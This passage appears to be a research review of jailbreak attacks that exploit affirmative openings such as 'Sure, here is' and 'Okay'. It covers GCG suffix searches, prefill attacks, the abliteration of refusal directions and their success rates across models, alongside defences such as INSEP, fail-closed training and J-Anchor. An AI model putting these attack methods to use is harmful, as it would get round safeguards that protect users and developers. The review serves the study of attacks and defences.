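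The attack improved mainly because replies that were not direct refusals more often went on to comply. With 20-token suffixes and one chosen opening, the share of Llama-3's replies that were not direct refusals rose from 54% to 76%, and the success rate among those replies rose from 24% to 72%. The first change alone would have brought the overall success rate to about 18% and the second alone to about 39%, while together they brought it to 54.6%. On Gemma-2, direct refusals increased from 4% to 17%, but overall success still rose from 11.2% to 42.0%.

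When the attack worked, the chosen openings also produced more harmful replies than the old target did. Zhu and colleagues had a second judge compare each reply with one from a model without refusal training. The attacked model's reply won about 10% of the comparisons with the old target and 30% to 50% with the chosen openings. They say none of the models gave materially harmful information that people couldn't find on the internet.

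Even so, fixing the opening in advance may not be the best approach. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) uses a search that rewards harmful replies directly, and reports better results than AdvPrefix on Llama-3-8B. The advantage was larger on a version of the model protected by circuit breakers, a defence that acts on the model's internal calculations.

### How much stricter judging explains

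Part of the decline could be an effect of stricter judging. Zhu and colleagues checked this by scoring the same replies with four judges. These are the results for the version of GCG that writes the whole prompt:

| Judge | Llama-3, "Sure" | Llama-3, chosen opening | Gemma-2, "Sure" | Gemma-2, chosen opening |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| JailbreakBench | 38.0% | 82.2% | 20.1% | 70.6% |
| HarmBench | 27.8% | 82.2% | 21.5% | 66.3% |
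| StrongREJECT | 14.5% | 84.2% | 9.4% | 64.3% |
| Zhu and colleagues | 14.1% | 79.5% | 7.4% | 51.2% |

The result for "Sure" on Llama-3 ranges from 14% to 38% depending on which of the four judges is used. On Llama-2, the range is only 41% to 49%. The judge's strictness matters most for models that agree without complying. But the chosen openings did far better than "Sure" on Llama-3 and Gemma-2 under every judge, so stricter judging can't explain that gap. The comparison also answers the possible objection that Zhu and colleagues used their own judge both to choose the openings and to score the attacks in the main results.

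Comparisons with 2023 results are less reliable. Zou and colleagues reported a 56% success rate for GCG on Llama-2-7B-Chat with a separate suffix for each request. Zhu and colleagues got 13% to 26% on the same model, whose weights had not changed. The difference must come from the requests, the search settings and the scoring. A similar difference could affect any comparison between a 2023 result for an older model and a later result for a newer one.

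### How much house style explains

A model may also avoid "Sure" because its developer disliked the habit. Willison (2024), a software developer who writes about language models, quoted from Anthropic's system prompt, the text the company puts before each conversation in its apps. In it, Anthropic told Claude to respond directly, without filler such as "Certainly!", "Absolutely!" or "Sure!". In *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt*, Willison (2025) suggests that a system prompt often works as a list of things the model used to do before its developer told it to stop. If so, Claude had been opening with these words often enough to annoy people.

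According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, updates to these prompts do not apply to the API, so researchers who test Claude through the API don't get the instruction. Developers can train the same preference into the model. Breunig (2025), in *comparing system prompts across claude versions*, noticed that Anthropic had removed a set of short corrections between Claude 3.7 and Claude 4, although the new model still handled the one he tried. He inferred that Anthropic had moved them into training. A rule about openings could have been moved the same way, but his example was a question about counting letters, so it doesn't show that one was.

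Data cleaning could have the same effect. *How Does Prefix Matter in Reasoning Model Tuning?* (2026) describes removing stock introductions such as "Certainly! Here's" as a common step in preparing alignment data. A model trained on the cleaned data would have fewer affirmative openings to imitate when answering either harmless or harmful requests.

An attack's output looks more natural when it follows the model's usual style. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) compared two versions of GCG, one with the standard affirmative target and one with an objective based on entropy, a measure of how spread out the model's predictions are. The affirmative version led the model to repeat the target phrase word for word, while the entropy version's harmful answers mostly followed the style the model uses for harmless requests. By the end of the search, however,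 the affirmative version's answers generally scored as more harmful.

A change of style can account for a low elicitation probability, and it fits the "Here" experiment on Llama-3 well. It doesn't explain why a model that has already said "Sure, here is" so often fails to give a harmful answer. Gemma-2 directly refused only 4% of requests but gave a harmful answer to only 11.2%, so avoiding the word "Sure" can't be what protected it.

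### Training on the phrase, or recovery in general

Zhu and colleagues suggest that the continuation rate is low because developers might have used the well-known "Sure, here is" openings in fine-tuning, to teach models either to avoid them or to correct themselves afterwards. Developers have to write the openings for such training, so the model may learn to recover only from the ones they thought of. All five researchers worked at Meta, which makes the Llama models, but they offer this explanation as a guess, not as an account of how Meta trained Llama. In the abstract of their 2025 version, they write that alignment "fails to generalize to new prefixes", where the first version had "struggles". The firmer wording still describes only how the models behave, not what developers trained them on.

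The timing is compatible with their guess. "Sure, here is" had been a public attack target since July 2023. In April 2024, *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* proposed recovery training and also suggested filtering out affirmative openings altogether. Meta released Llama-3 the same month, so it can't have followed the paper, but it could have had the same idea.

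The choice of opening mattered less on earlier models. *On the Safety of Open-Sourced Large Language Models* (2023) tried four affirmative openings on models such as Vicuna and ChatGLM and found negligible differences in most cases, though a bare "Sure" sometimes did worse. By late 2024, changing the opening could quadruple the success rate on Llama-3. However, the 2023 attack also reversed negations in the model's reply, which may have made refusal harder after any of the openings.

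If developers had trained a model against "Sure, here is" alone, it should break off after that phrase and continue after others. The success of the chosen openings fits this explanation, but they would also have succeeded without any such training. Suppose ten openings have continuation rates between 5% and 75%, for reasons unrelated to safety training, and "Sure, here is" has a rate of 20%. An attacker who tests all ten and keeps the best gets a rate of 75%. Zhu and colleagues selected their openings in much this way, and also allowed them to be longer and more specific than "Sure, here is".

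Two of their other results count against the narrow explanation that models learned to stop specifically after "Sure, here is". In one printed example, the model opened with "Here is a guide" and then refused, so recovery wasn't limited to replies that began with "Sure". And when GCG could write the whole prompt for Llama-3.1, the old target succeeded 47.0% of the time, compared with 58.9% for the chosen opening. With AutoDAN, the rates were similar, at 51.0% and 59.6%. If the narrow explanation were right, the gap should have been much wider.

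A model with a general ability to recover would be protected after any affirmative opening. A 70% attack success rate on Llama-3 rules out a strong form of this ability, but there are signs of a weaker one. With one chosen opening and a 20-token suffix, 49% of the Gemma-2 replies that got past a direct refusal still failed, compared with 45% for Llama-3.1, 28% for Llama-3 and 20% for Llama-2. However, most of these failures were unfaithful replies, which a model might write either because a strange suffix has confused it or because it has learned to withhold the answer.

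The evidence therefore suggests that models can recover after some openings other than "Sure, here is", but that this depends heavily on the wording. To measure how much of the recovery comes from training on "Sure" itself, researchers would need to prefill openings of the same length and detail, some well known as attack targets and some not, and compare models released before and after July 2023.

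## Whether "OK", "Yes" or another opening works better

There is no good evidence that "OK" or "Yes" generally works better than "Sure". A search found no study that compares the three words with everything else held fixed, though one may exist. Changing the word can get a reply past a filter that blocks "Sure", but the reply can still turn into a refusal. Most other defences don't depend on which agreeing word the model uses. In the experiments closest to a direct test, the words after the agreeing word and the punctuation around it made a large difference.

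### What a synonym changes

Suppose a developer blocks every reply that begins with "Sure", and an attacker finds a suffix that makes the model begin with "OK" in 40% of its replies. The filter lets those replies through. With invented continuation rates of 60% for a model that rarely recovers and 5% for one that usually does, the chance of a harmful answer is

0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 for the model that rarely recovers, and

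0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02 for the model that usually recovers.

The filter passes the same share of replies from both models, so an attacker who counted only the replies that passed would think the attack worked equally well on both.

| Defence | Effect of replacing "Sure" with "OK" |
| --- | --- |
| Filter on listed openings | Gets past it, unless "OK" is also listed |
| Refusal phrase check | None, because neither word is a refusal phrase |
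| Detector that uses "Sure" as a reference | Probably little, because the detector supplies its own "Sure" |
| Recovery training | Unknown; it depends on how well the training generalises |
| Judge that reads the whole reply | None, unless the rest of the reply changes |

The developer could add "OK" to the filter, but would then also need to add "Okay", "Yes", "Of course", "Here is" and their equivalents in other languages. These words also begin ordinary helpful replies, so a longer list would block more harmless answers.

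A refusal phrase check gives the same score to "Sure, here is the secret" and "OK, here is the secret", so the opening can affect the score only by changing what the model writes next.

GradSafe and Token Highlighter supply their own affirmative word or sentence, so the model's opening doesn't affect the calculation. Asking the model to start with "OK" instead does change the prompt slightly, which could change the detector's score, but the published tests of these two defences don't cover this.

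A synonym for "Sure" could matter most against recovery training. Qi and colleagues' training still worked on harmful answers written by a different model, but Zhu and colleagues got much higher success rates by replacing "Sure, here is" with longer, more specific openings. Neither result shows whether "OK" alone would work.

Two other wording changes don't show whether a different opening works better, for similar reasons. Dropping "Sure" from "Sure, here is" made the target easier to elicit from Llama-3 but had little effect on compliance. The switch from "Sure" to "Step" against R2D2 came with a new prompt, so the effect of the opening alone is unclear.

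"Yes" is a natural answer to "Can you explain this trick?" but an odd one to "Explain this trick", so the chance of eliciting it probably depends on how the user phrases the request.

### "Sure" and "Absolutely" in 2023

*On the Safety of Open-Sourced Large Language Models* compared two affirmative words in otherwise identical openings. The researchers forced four small open models to begin their replies with a chosen phrase, sent each model 520 harmful requests, and had another language model judge whether the replies were harmful.

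| Forced opening | Vicuna | ChatGLM2 | Marcoroni | Llama-2-LoRA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Sure, here is" | 91.2% | 86.5% | 88.7% | 68.7% |
| "Absolutely, here is" | 90.2% | 69.4% | 83.1% | 65.8% |
| "Sure" | 85.4% | 56.0% | 83.1% | 33.3% |

"Absolutely" did slightly worse than "Sure" on three models and 17 percentage points worse on ChatGLM2. A bare "Sure" did about 6 points worse than "Sure, here is" on two models and more than 30 points worse on the other two. The words "here is" have to introduce something, while almost anything can follow a bare "Sure". A bare "OK" might have the same weakness, but the study didn't test "OK" or "Yes".

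The study also scored the replies with a list of refusal phrases, which largely missed the problem with the bare "Sure". On Llama-2-LoRA, the list counted 79.4% of these replies as successes, compared with 33.3% for the judge. On ChatGLM2, the list counted 89.0% and the judge 56.0%.

The attack also replaced negative words such as "sorry" and "cannot" throughout the reply, which removed many of the phrases on the list. Without these replacements, the differences between openings might be larger.

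### The same word with different punctuation

Wang, Dravid and colleagues tested "Okay" more recently, in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026). (They are a different group from the Wang, Chen and colleagues who compared openings in the prompt and in the reply.) They gave the base model Olmo-3-7B the safe and unsafe prompts in XSTest and prefilled its replies with different openings. A classifier marked whether each reply was a refusal and whether it contained harmful content.

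Of the replies to unsafe prompts, 42.4% were harmful when they began with "Okay" and a comma, compared with only 0.2% when they began with a full stop and two line breaks before "Okay". In the printed examples, the model went straight into instructions after the comma, but with the line breaks it first considered the request and described it as "a serious and illegal question".

Wang and colleagues report similar behaviour for "Sure". This is the closest to a direct comparison between the two words, and it suggests that swapping them matters less on this model than changing the punctuation. It also shows that whether "OK" works depends on the surrounding text. "Okay" at the start of a sentence and "Okay" after a paragraph break are different contexts for a language model, and different kinds of text may have followed them in training.

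When the response opened with "I'm sorry", the base model refused safe prompts, such as how to stop a Python process, as well as unsafe ones. The "Okay" opening with line breaks was more selective. It made the base model behave more like Olmo versions with further training, which refuse unsafe prompts more often than safe ones.

The result comes from one base model and short questions with no adversarial suffix. Chat models have had refusal training, and their chat format usually marks where the reply begins, so the same punctuation might affect them much less.

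### 23 kinds of opening on 50 models

The largest study of prefills also varied the opening, but it compared categories of prefill rather than individual words. Struppek and colleagues tested 23 kinds of prefill on 50 open-weight models from six providers. Their main set had 179 unambiguously harmful requests, mostly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

A language model with its refusals removed wrote most of the prefills. For each request, it produced five variants of each kind, or 115 prefills in total. Neither judge model saw the prefill, so the harmful content had to be in the text that the tested model added. A response counted as a success only if one judge gave it a helpfulness score of at least 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1 and the other labelled it harmful.

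Averaged over six large recent models, the success rates were:

| Kind of opening | Average success rate |
| --- | --- |
| Generic agreement, such as "Sure, I can help you with that" | 19.6% |
| Agreement that names the request | 47.1% |
| Best of the 23 kinds | 73.7% |

Naming the request more than doubled the success rate, and more elaborate openings did even better. A generic "Sure" worked poorly on these models, but this doesn't show that they had learned to resist the word, because a generic agreement, like the bare "Sure" in 2023, also leaves the rest of the response unspecified.

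A request counts as a success if any one of its five variants works, so two openings with the same reported percentage can differ greatly in how often a single attempt succeeds. Suppose openings A and B both succeed on 20 of 100 requests. On each of those 20 requests, all five variants of A work, but only one variant of B does. Both openings have a reported rate of 20%, but a single attempt succeeds 20% of the time with A and 4% with B.

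By the same reasoning, the generic figure of 19.6% could mean a single-attempt rate anywhere from 3.9% to 19.6%, and the 47.1% figure could mean a rate from 9.4% to 47.1%. The gap between the two kinds of opening could therefore be larger or smaller with only one attempt.

The generic category can't separate "Sure" from "OK" either. Its five variants could all begin with "Sure", or one could begin with "Of course" and another with "Yes". Because the category has a single score, we can't tell whether one variant caused every success or all five worked equally well. Comparing the words would require a separate result for each one, with the rest of the text kept the same.

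The average also combines prefills placed at different points in the output. Four of the six models received the prefill at the start of their hidden reasoning. GPT-OSS-120B received it at the start of the final answer, with the reasoning left out, and Qwen3-Next Instruct has no separate reasoning stage. So the 19.6% doesn't measure only visible replies that begin with "Sure".

Struppek and colleagues also sent each request 115 times without a prefill to check how often repeated attempts alone would succeed. DeepSeek-R1 gave at least one harmful reply to 83% of requests, so the high success rate of prefill attacks on this model is due less to the prefills than it seems. Most of the other large models refused more consistently without a prefill, and prefills made a bigger difference to them.

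When an attacker could try all 115 prefills, success approached 100% on nearly every model, with a low of 75% on Qwen3-Next Thinking. On that model, the best single kind of opening succeeded about 32% of the time, and an opening tailored to the model succeeded 54.8% of the time. This again suggests that fitting the opening to the model works better than looking for one word that works on every model. Larger models were generally no more resistant than smaller ones from the same family.

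Both judges were automatic. A manual check found a few errors in each direction, which did not appear to affect the overall trends. Nobody checked whether the harmful answers were correct.

### One sentence in three formats

*Sockpuppetting* (Dotsinski and Eustratiadis, 2026) tested three formats of a prefilled opening, with nearly the same content in each, on 520 harmful requests with Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-7B. The plain version was a sentence that began "Sure, here is" and named the request. The second added a colon and a line break at the end, and the third dropped the agreement and turned the rest into a bold title.

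The plain sentence worked on 77.1% of requests to Llama, the figure Do cites. It peaked at slightly above 60% on Qwen, where the version with the colon and line break worked on almost every request. That version was also the best on Gemma, but it worked on only 23.1% of requests. The title did worst overall, although it still beat their suffix attack on all three models.

The best format therefore depended on the model, even with the same agreeing words. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis suggest that a model may reject an opening that differs too much from its usual style. They also noticed that none of the three models tended to begin with "Sure", even when answering harmless requests.

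Their suffix results were much weaker. For 100 of the requests, they ran a separate GCG search for a suffix that would make the model produce the opening itself. Without any attack, all three models refused more than 93% of requests, and the suffixes barely reduced refusals on Llama and Gemma. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis think the most likely reason is that newer models are better trained against familiar attacks.

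Their data suggest that weak searches were at least part of the reason. A suffix fitted to 25 requests generally did better on new requests than separate suffixes did on the requests they were made for. If one suffix can work on many requests, a search on a single request should in principle find one as good, so its failure doesn't show that the model was robust. The suffixes were also at most ten tokens long, half the length of the shorter suffixes in Zhu and colleagues' tests.

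In one run of the 25-request search, they accidentally used a target that began with a full stop and "Here is" instead of "Sure, here is". They expected it to do worse, but it did much better on Gemma and Qwen, reaching 57% on Qwen, and made almost no difference on Llama. However, the run with the standard target had succeeded on only one of 100 requests to Qwen, which they think was probably a failure of the search. The large gap on Qwen may therefore be weak evidence about the effect of "Sure".

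They also searched for text to put at the start of the reply, just before an opening such as "Here is how to". On Llama, a search that ended with a loss of 1.45 succeeded on 3 of 100 requests, while one that ended at 0.55 succeeded on 71. On Gemma, searches that ended at 0.50 to 0.55 succeeded less than half as often as the Llama search that ended at 0.55. Gemma would produce the opening and then abruptly refuse. It had a high elicitation probability and a low continuation rate, as Gemma-2 did in Zhu and colleagues' tests.

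All of these figures come from three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, with one reply per request and one judge model. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis replaced their first judge because it tended to mark replies as refusals when they complied but included a warning. They checked some of the new judge's decisions by hand and thought it made too few errors to change their conclusions.

They also made a few attempts on Claude Haiku 4.5, whose API accepted prefills at the time. After a "Sure, here is" opening, the model listed some general steps, then stopped and refused to continue. These attempts are too few to estimate a success rate, but this response shows why a single label of "refused" or "complied" can be too simple.

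### Openings in models that reason first

In a reasoning model, "Okay" may not express agreement. Wang and colleagues found that "Okay" opens 83% of the synthetic reasoning traces (written-out chains of reasoning) in the data for Olmo-3-7B's mid-training, a late stage of pretraining that uses selected text. A trace that begins "Okay, let me think about this" can end in either an answer or a refusal.

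They measured the effect of this association on mathematics. Prefilling the "Okay" with line breaks raised Olmo-3-7B's accuracy on 500 competition problems from 42% to 78% without changing its weights. A version of the model trained by reinforcement learning (RL) to solve problems reached 75%. For Qwen3-14B, their method selected "Alright" instead, and for Llama-3.1-8B, none of the openings they tried was effective.

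To find out whether the meaning of the word mattered, they replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout the mid-training data and retrained the model. Before the change, a "Chicken" opening led to an accuracy of 2.4%, and in one case the model invented a problem about chicken nuggets. Afterwards, accuracy with the "Chicken" opening was 37.2%, about the same as the 38.3% for "Okay" on the retrained model. (Both figures are lower than the 78% because these models had a tenth of the mid-training.)

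The effect of an opening can therefore come from the text that followed it in training, whatever the word means. Even two synonyms could affect refusals differently if one often precedes reasoning and the other a direct answer. Wang and colleagues did not run the "chicken" experiment on harmful requests, so the point about refusals is an extrapolation.

The retraining also shows that a model can still respond to a word it has almost stopped producing. Removing "okay" from the mid-training data lowered the word's probability after the line breaks from 0.15 to about 0.0000005. Yet when the researchers supplied the word, the model still reasoned after it and solved about as many problems as with "Chicken". Training a model to avoid "Sure" might therefore not protect it from a prefill that supplies the word.

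RL mainly changed how likely the models were to use certain openings. On mathematics problems, it raised the probability of opening with "Okay" from 0.14 to 0.65 in Olmo, and with "Alright" from 0.04 to 0.58 in Qwen. Given the same text, each model's predictions after the first two tokens were similar before and after RL. A reasoning model may therefore begin with "Okay" very often for reasons unrelated to agreeing to harmful requests.

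The word's position also mattered. Inserting "Okay" at the start of the first or second paragraph gave an accuracy of 69% to 71%, compared with 38% without it. Inserting it at the start of later paragraphs lowered accuracy to between 23% and 30%. What a model has already written can outweigh a word's usual effect, which is another reason to expect a visible "OK" to have less influence after a long passage of reasoning.

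Struppek and colleagues found that reasoning doesn't reliably protect a model from a prefill. When they put the prefill at the start of the reasoning, successful attacks on the DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3, GLM-4.7 and Kimi-K2-Thinking models usually produced the harmful content in the reasoning, and the model often then refused in its final answer. They counted these cases as successes because the reasoning contained organised, detailed help, and someone running an open-weight model can read it. A phrase check or judge applied only to the final answer would have counted many of them as refusals.

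GPT-OSS-120B was more resistant to attacks that began in its reasoning, which worked on only 25% of requests even with every prefill available. The model usually explained briefly why it couldn't allow the request and then refused. When the attack left the reasoning empty and prefilled the final answer, the success rate rose to at least 99%, so the model's refusals evidently depended largely on its reasoning.

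Leaving out the reasoning also reduced GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy on the 500 mathematics problems, which fell from 96.2% by 10 to 54 percentage points with almost all kinds of prefill. Struppek and colleagues point out that many harmful requests depend more on recalling facts than on reasoning, so the loss may not hinder an attacker much. Some recent Qwen models largely continued to reason despite the attempt to make them skip it.

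### How certain the model is when it agrees

Another way to study openings is to measure how undecided the model was when it generated them. Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Instincts*, used entropy, which is

H = −Σ P(v | c) × log P(v | c),

summed over every token *v* that could come next in context *c*. If a model gives "I" a probability of 0.95 and "Sure" 0.05, the entropy is about 0.20. If it gives each word 0.5, the entropy is about 0.69. Lower entropy means that the model has concentrated its probability on fewer options.

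They tested four chat models with 1,000 jailbreak attempts and averaged the entropy over all the tokens in each reply.

| Model | Refusals | Harmful replies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.48 | 1.16 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.67 | 1.16 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.91 | 1.41 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.65 | 1.02 |

They also sorted tokens into groups. Words that express refusal or describe a risk, such as "Sorry", "cannot" and "illegal", had the lowest entropy, words that signal compliance had the highest, and ordinary words were in between. The compliance group included "Sure", "Certainly", "Of course" and "Here", but also words such as "build" and "steps" that can appear anywhere in an answer. The listed examples did not include "OK" or "Yes", and the results are for whole groups, so they don't rank individual openings.

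Shen and colleagues conclude that the models "know" when they should refuse. A simpler explanation is that refusals are formulaic. Once a model has written "I cannot", only a few continuations are common, whereas a long answer can continue in many ways whether or not it is harmful. Comparing harmful answers with equally long harmless ones would help separate doubt about the request from ordinary variety in wording.

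Entropy also can't show whether "OK" is a better opening than "Sure" for a given request. The model has one set of probabilities for the first token, and so one entropy, whichever word it produces. If "Sure" and "OK" have different average entropies, they appeared after different prompts or at different places in the replies. First-token entropy doesn't measure the continuation rate either, since a model may answer fully after "Sure" even when that entropy was high.

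The measure was more useful as a training signal. Shen and colleagues rewarded models for low-entropy replies to about 15,000 prompts, without labelling which replies were safe. Llama-3.1-8B's average rate of resisting 20 kinds of jailbreak rose from 84.3% to 99.1%. Rewarding high-entropy replies lowered the rate to 72.1%, and random rewards had almost no effect. The training encouraged refusals in general without using a list of openings, but training for too long also made the models refuse some harmless questions.

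## Defences that do not depend on one opening word

Several other defences from 2025 and 2026 also do not rely on a particular opening. Some train a model to refuse after many different openings, or to have several independent ways of refusing. Others act while the model generates its reply, make it decide whether to help before it answers, or check the conversation from outside the model. The most detailed evidence comes from four preprints in which researchers tested their own defences.

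### Training on 86 openings

Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, trained models to refuse after any of 86 affirmative openings. These included "Sure, here is", "Of course, here is" and "Absolutely, here is", and the beginnings of numbered lists, headings and code blocks. At every training step, the program picked a new opening at random for each harmful request. Qi and colleagues' recovery training also taught models to refuse partway through a response, but after part of a harmful answer instead of a short opening.

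A model that has only memorised the 86 training phrases might, to use invented numbers, give a harmful answer after 2% of them but after 60% of other openings. Testing it on the training phrases would show a 2% failure rate and miss the problem. Brugere and colleagues therefore tested the models on openings they had left out of the training. Some were an agreeing phrase followed by a colon and a line break, and others turned the request into a title. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis had used much the same two formats.

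The test openings were new but fairly similar to the training ones, which already included agreeing phrases and headings. The results therefore show that the training carries over to similar openings, but they are weaker evidence for unusual ones. Brugere and colleagues do not give separate results for "Sure", "OK" or "Yes".

They scored the replies from 0 to 1 with StrongREJECT's small trained judge. Averaged over eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, the harm score after a prefill was 0.036 with INSEP and 0.339 with no defence. Latent adversarial training (LAT), which disturbs a model's internal calculations during training to provoke harmful answers, scored 0.003. But on the smallest Llama model, LAT also refused 86% of harmless requests, so a low harm score can come from a model that refuses almost everything.

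INSEP mainly defends against abliteration, an attack that edits an open-weight model's parameters to permanently remove its refusal direction. This direction is the difference between the model's average activations, the lists of numbers each layer produces, for harmful and harmless prompts. Researchers call it the refusal direction because a model usually stops refusing when they remove it. INSEP trains the model to have similar activations along this direction for both kinds of prompt, which leaves little difference for an attacker to find.

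Brugere and colleagues measured how much the 86 openings added to this by training Qwen2.5-7B with and without them:

| Model | Harm score after a prefill |
| --- | --- |
| No defence | 0.101 |
| INSEP without the openings | 0.062 |
| INSEP with the openings | 0.022 |

The openings account for about half of the improvement. When the researchers kept the openings but dropped the part of the loss that targets the refusal direction, the score fell to 0.010, so the protection against prefills doesn't seem to depend on that part.

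Adding the openings to another defence, ReFAT, cut its harm score from 0.532 to 0.199, which was still worse than the undefended model's 0.101. A third defence, ART, already used harmful openings in its training and scored 0.302. Training on a range of openings can help, but the model's safety also depends on the rest of its training.

INSEP had little effect on ordinary use of Qwen2.5-7B, whose refusal rate on harmless requests rose from 5.1% to 6.4%. Phi-4 had the worst rate, about 22%. The defence did almost nothing against an attacker who retrained the model. After 100 steps of harmful fine-tuning, a small Llama model had a harm score of 0.717 with INSEP and 0.727 without it.

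### Giving the model several ways to refuse

Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, also worked with refusal directions, but tried to give the model more of them. In engineering, a fail-closed system denies access when part of it breaks. Ordinary safety training produces models that fail open. When Coalson and Hong removed a single refusal direction from Llama-3-8B, the model gave harmful answers to more than 90% of harmful requests. All six prompt-based attacks they tested, including GCG, also weakened the model's activations along this direction, by up to 83%.

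Their training has up to ten rounds, each with three steps:

1. A program finds a direction that the model currently relies on to refuse.
2. It blocks this direction and all the directions from earlier rounds.
3. It trains the model to refuse harmful requests anyway, while keeping its answers to harmless requests close to the original model's.

The program must also block the directions found in earlier rounds. Suppose a model's activations are just three numbers, (3, 2, 1), and the first two rounds have found that the model refuses by using the first number and then the second. Blocking only the second leaves (3, 0, 1), so the model can go back to using the first. Blocking both leaves (0, 0, 1), so the model has to learn a new way to refuse.

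Coalson and Hong tested this on Llama-3-8B. With the full method, removing all ten directions from the trained model raised the success rate of harmful requests from 0% to only 1%. With a version that blocked one direction at a time, removing all ten raised the rate to 97%. The full method evidently left the model with some other way to refuse, but it is less clear what that was, because the last five directions were barely active on harmful prompts.

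Coalson and Hong also tested Qi and colleagues' older recovery training on the same five models. They ran a new GCG search against every trained model. The table shows how often GCG suffixes succeeded and how many of 50 harmless but dangerous-sounding XSTest prompts each model answered.

| Model | GCG, no defence | GCG, recovery training | GCG, fail-closed | Harmless answered, no defence | Harmless answered, recovery training | Harmless answered, fail-closed |
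| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7B | 58.0% | 3.5% | 1.5% | 72% | 30% | 46% |
| Llama-3-8B | 17.5% | 8.5% | 1.0% | 98% | 26% | 92% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 59.5% | 8.0% | 3.0% | 98% | 40% | 88% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 40.0% | 23.5% | 1.0% | 100% | 100% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 46.0% | 43.0% | 2.0% | 94% | 98% | 96% |

Recovery training either made a model refuse most of the harmless prompts or left it fairly vulnerable to GCG. Fail-closed training did better on both measures for most of the models. But its training data included the other 200 harmless XSTest prompts, so the models may refuse harmless requests from other sources more often.

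Across all six attacks and five models, the average success rate was 1.6% with fail-closed training and 2.1% with LAT, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. With recovery training it was 11.1%, largely because the training did so little for Gemma-2-9B. An attack that reverses the order of the words in the request succeeded 82% of the time on that model, both before and after recovery training. When Coalson and Hong restored the refusal direction while the retrained model was generating its reply, the attack's success rate fell to zero, so the model still depended on that one direction even after learning to recover from an opening.

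Coalson and Hong also tested prefills, although the training did not use them. They prefilled each response with the first 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 tokens of the agreeing target phrase that GCG would use for that request. The average success rate fell from 49.6% to 21.7%, but results varied widely between models. The rate was at most 5.5% on both Gemma models and Qwen2.5-14B, while on Llama-3-8B it was between 83.5% and 87.5%. The other four models averaged about 6%.

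Llama-3-8B was also the model that fail-closed training protected best against attacks in the prompt, which succeeded 0.5% of the time. Its results are close to Qi and colleagues' extreme case of a model that never starts a harmful answer but always completes one. Coalson and Hong conclude that some models may still need explicit training on prefills. They didn't run the other defences on this test, so the results don't show which defence handles prefills best.

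An attacker can also keep trying. When a program sent up to 7,200 variations of each request, with shuffled letters and random capitals, at least one variation succeeded for 14% of requests to the defended Llama-2-7B and 12% of requests to the defended Gemma-2-2B. Without the defence, the figures were 98% and 82%.

Each training step takes about twice as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning, compared with 11 times as much for LAT. Coalson and Hong did not test reasoning models, which might refuse differently. They thank anonymous reviewers in their acknowledgements, so the work has probably had some peer review.

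### Restoring refusals while the model replies

A defence can also act on the reply itself. *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* proposes a kind of prefill for defenders, in which the software starts the reply with a single token that the model's refusals usually share. If the token is "I", the model can still answer a harmless request with "I'd be happy to help". As with SafeDecoding, though, an attacker's prefill can take up the position where the defence would act.

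In *J-Anchor*, Yang, Zhao and Li (2026) describe a method that keeps working after the first token. They used the Jacobian lens, a tool that estimates which words the model's activations at a given point are pushing it towards. With it, they measured a refusal signal, from words such as "sorry" and "cannot", and a harmfulness signal, from words such as "illegal" and "dangerous".

Just before the reply began, the harmfulness and refusal signals were both usually stronger for harmful requests than for harmless ones. Both weakened as the model processed more of a prefill, but the refusal signal weakened faster. By the end of the prefill, the refusal signal could be as low as it was for harmless text, while the harmfulness signal was still detectable. Once the model began generating its own text, the refusal signal recovered more strongly in failed attacks than in successful ones. A model that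 continues after "Sure" may therefore still have a detectable internal signal that the request is harmful.

J-Anchor uses the signals from just before the reply as a reference:

1. If neither signal is clearly higher than normal, the program leaves the reply alone.
2. Otherwise, it takes the stronger of the two signals and multiplies it by two or three, depending on the model, to set a target for refusal.
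3. While the model reads the prefill, the program tops up the refusal signal whenever it is below the target.
4. While the model writes the rest of the reply, the program steps in only if the refusal signal falls below its original level.

Take a request with an invented refusal signal of 2 and a harmfulness signal of 1.5, measured in standard deviations above the average for harmless text. With a multiplier of 3, the target is 6. If the refusal signal drops to 0.5 during the prefill, the program adds 5.5. Yang and colleagues call this restoring the refusal, but the target is well above the original signal, so the program also makes the model more inclined to refuse than it was at the start. (The real method makes this correction separately for several refusal directions in each of many layers.)

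J-Anchor was compared with Any-Depth Alignment (ADA), another defence that checks for safety while the model generates its reply. ADA has two versions, both designed for long prefills. ADA-LP has to learn from labelled examples of safe and unsafe text, while ADA-RK does not. The table gives the success rate of 500-token prefills on 313 harmful requests, and the share of 250 harmless XSTest prompts that each model refused without a prefill.

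| Defence | Llama-3.1-8B, attack success | Llama-3.1-8B, harmless refused | Gemma 4 E4B, attack success | Gemma 4 E4B, harmless refused | Qwen3.5-4B, attack success | Qwen3.5-4B, harmless refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 90.4% | 7.6% | 92.3% | 12.0% | 91.7% | 6.0% |
| ADA-RK | 6.4% | 40.8% | 0.3% | 37.6% | 0.0% | 48.0% |
| ADA-LP | 0.3% | 8.4% | 8.9% | 60.4% | 1.3% | 40.8% |
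| J-Anchor | 0.3% | 7.6% | 0.0% | 16.0% | 0.0% | 6.4% |

All three defences stopped most of the attacks, and J-Anchor refused far fewer harmless requests on Gemma and Qwen. However, a rival method's developers ran the ADA tests, and ADA's designers might have set it up differently. J-Anchor was also less effective on a fourth model, Qwen3-8B, where 11.5% of the long prefills still succeeded.

Attacks that used a short affirmative opening on the three models in the table succeeded between 54% and 89% of the time without a defence, and at most 3.8% of the time with J-Anchor.

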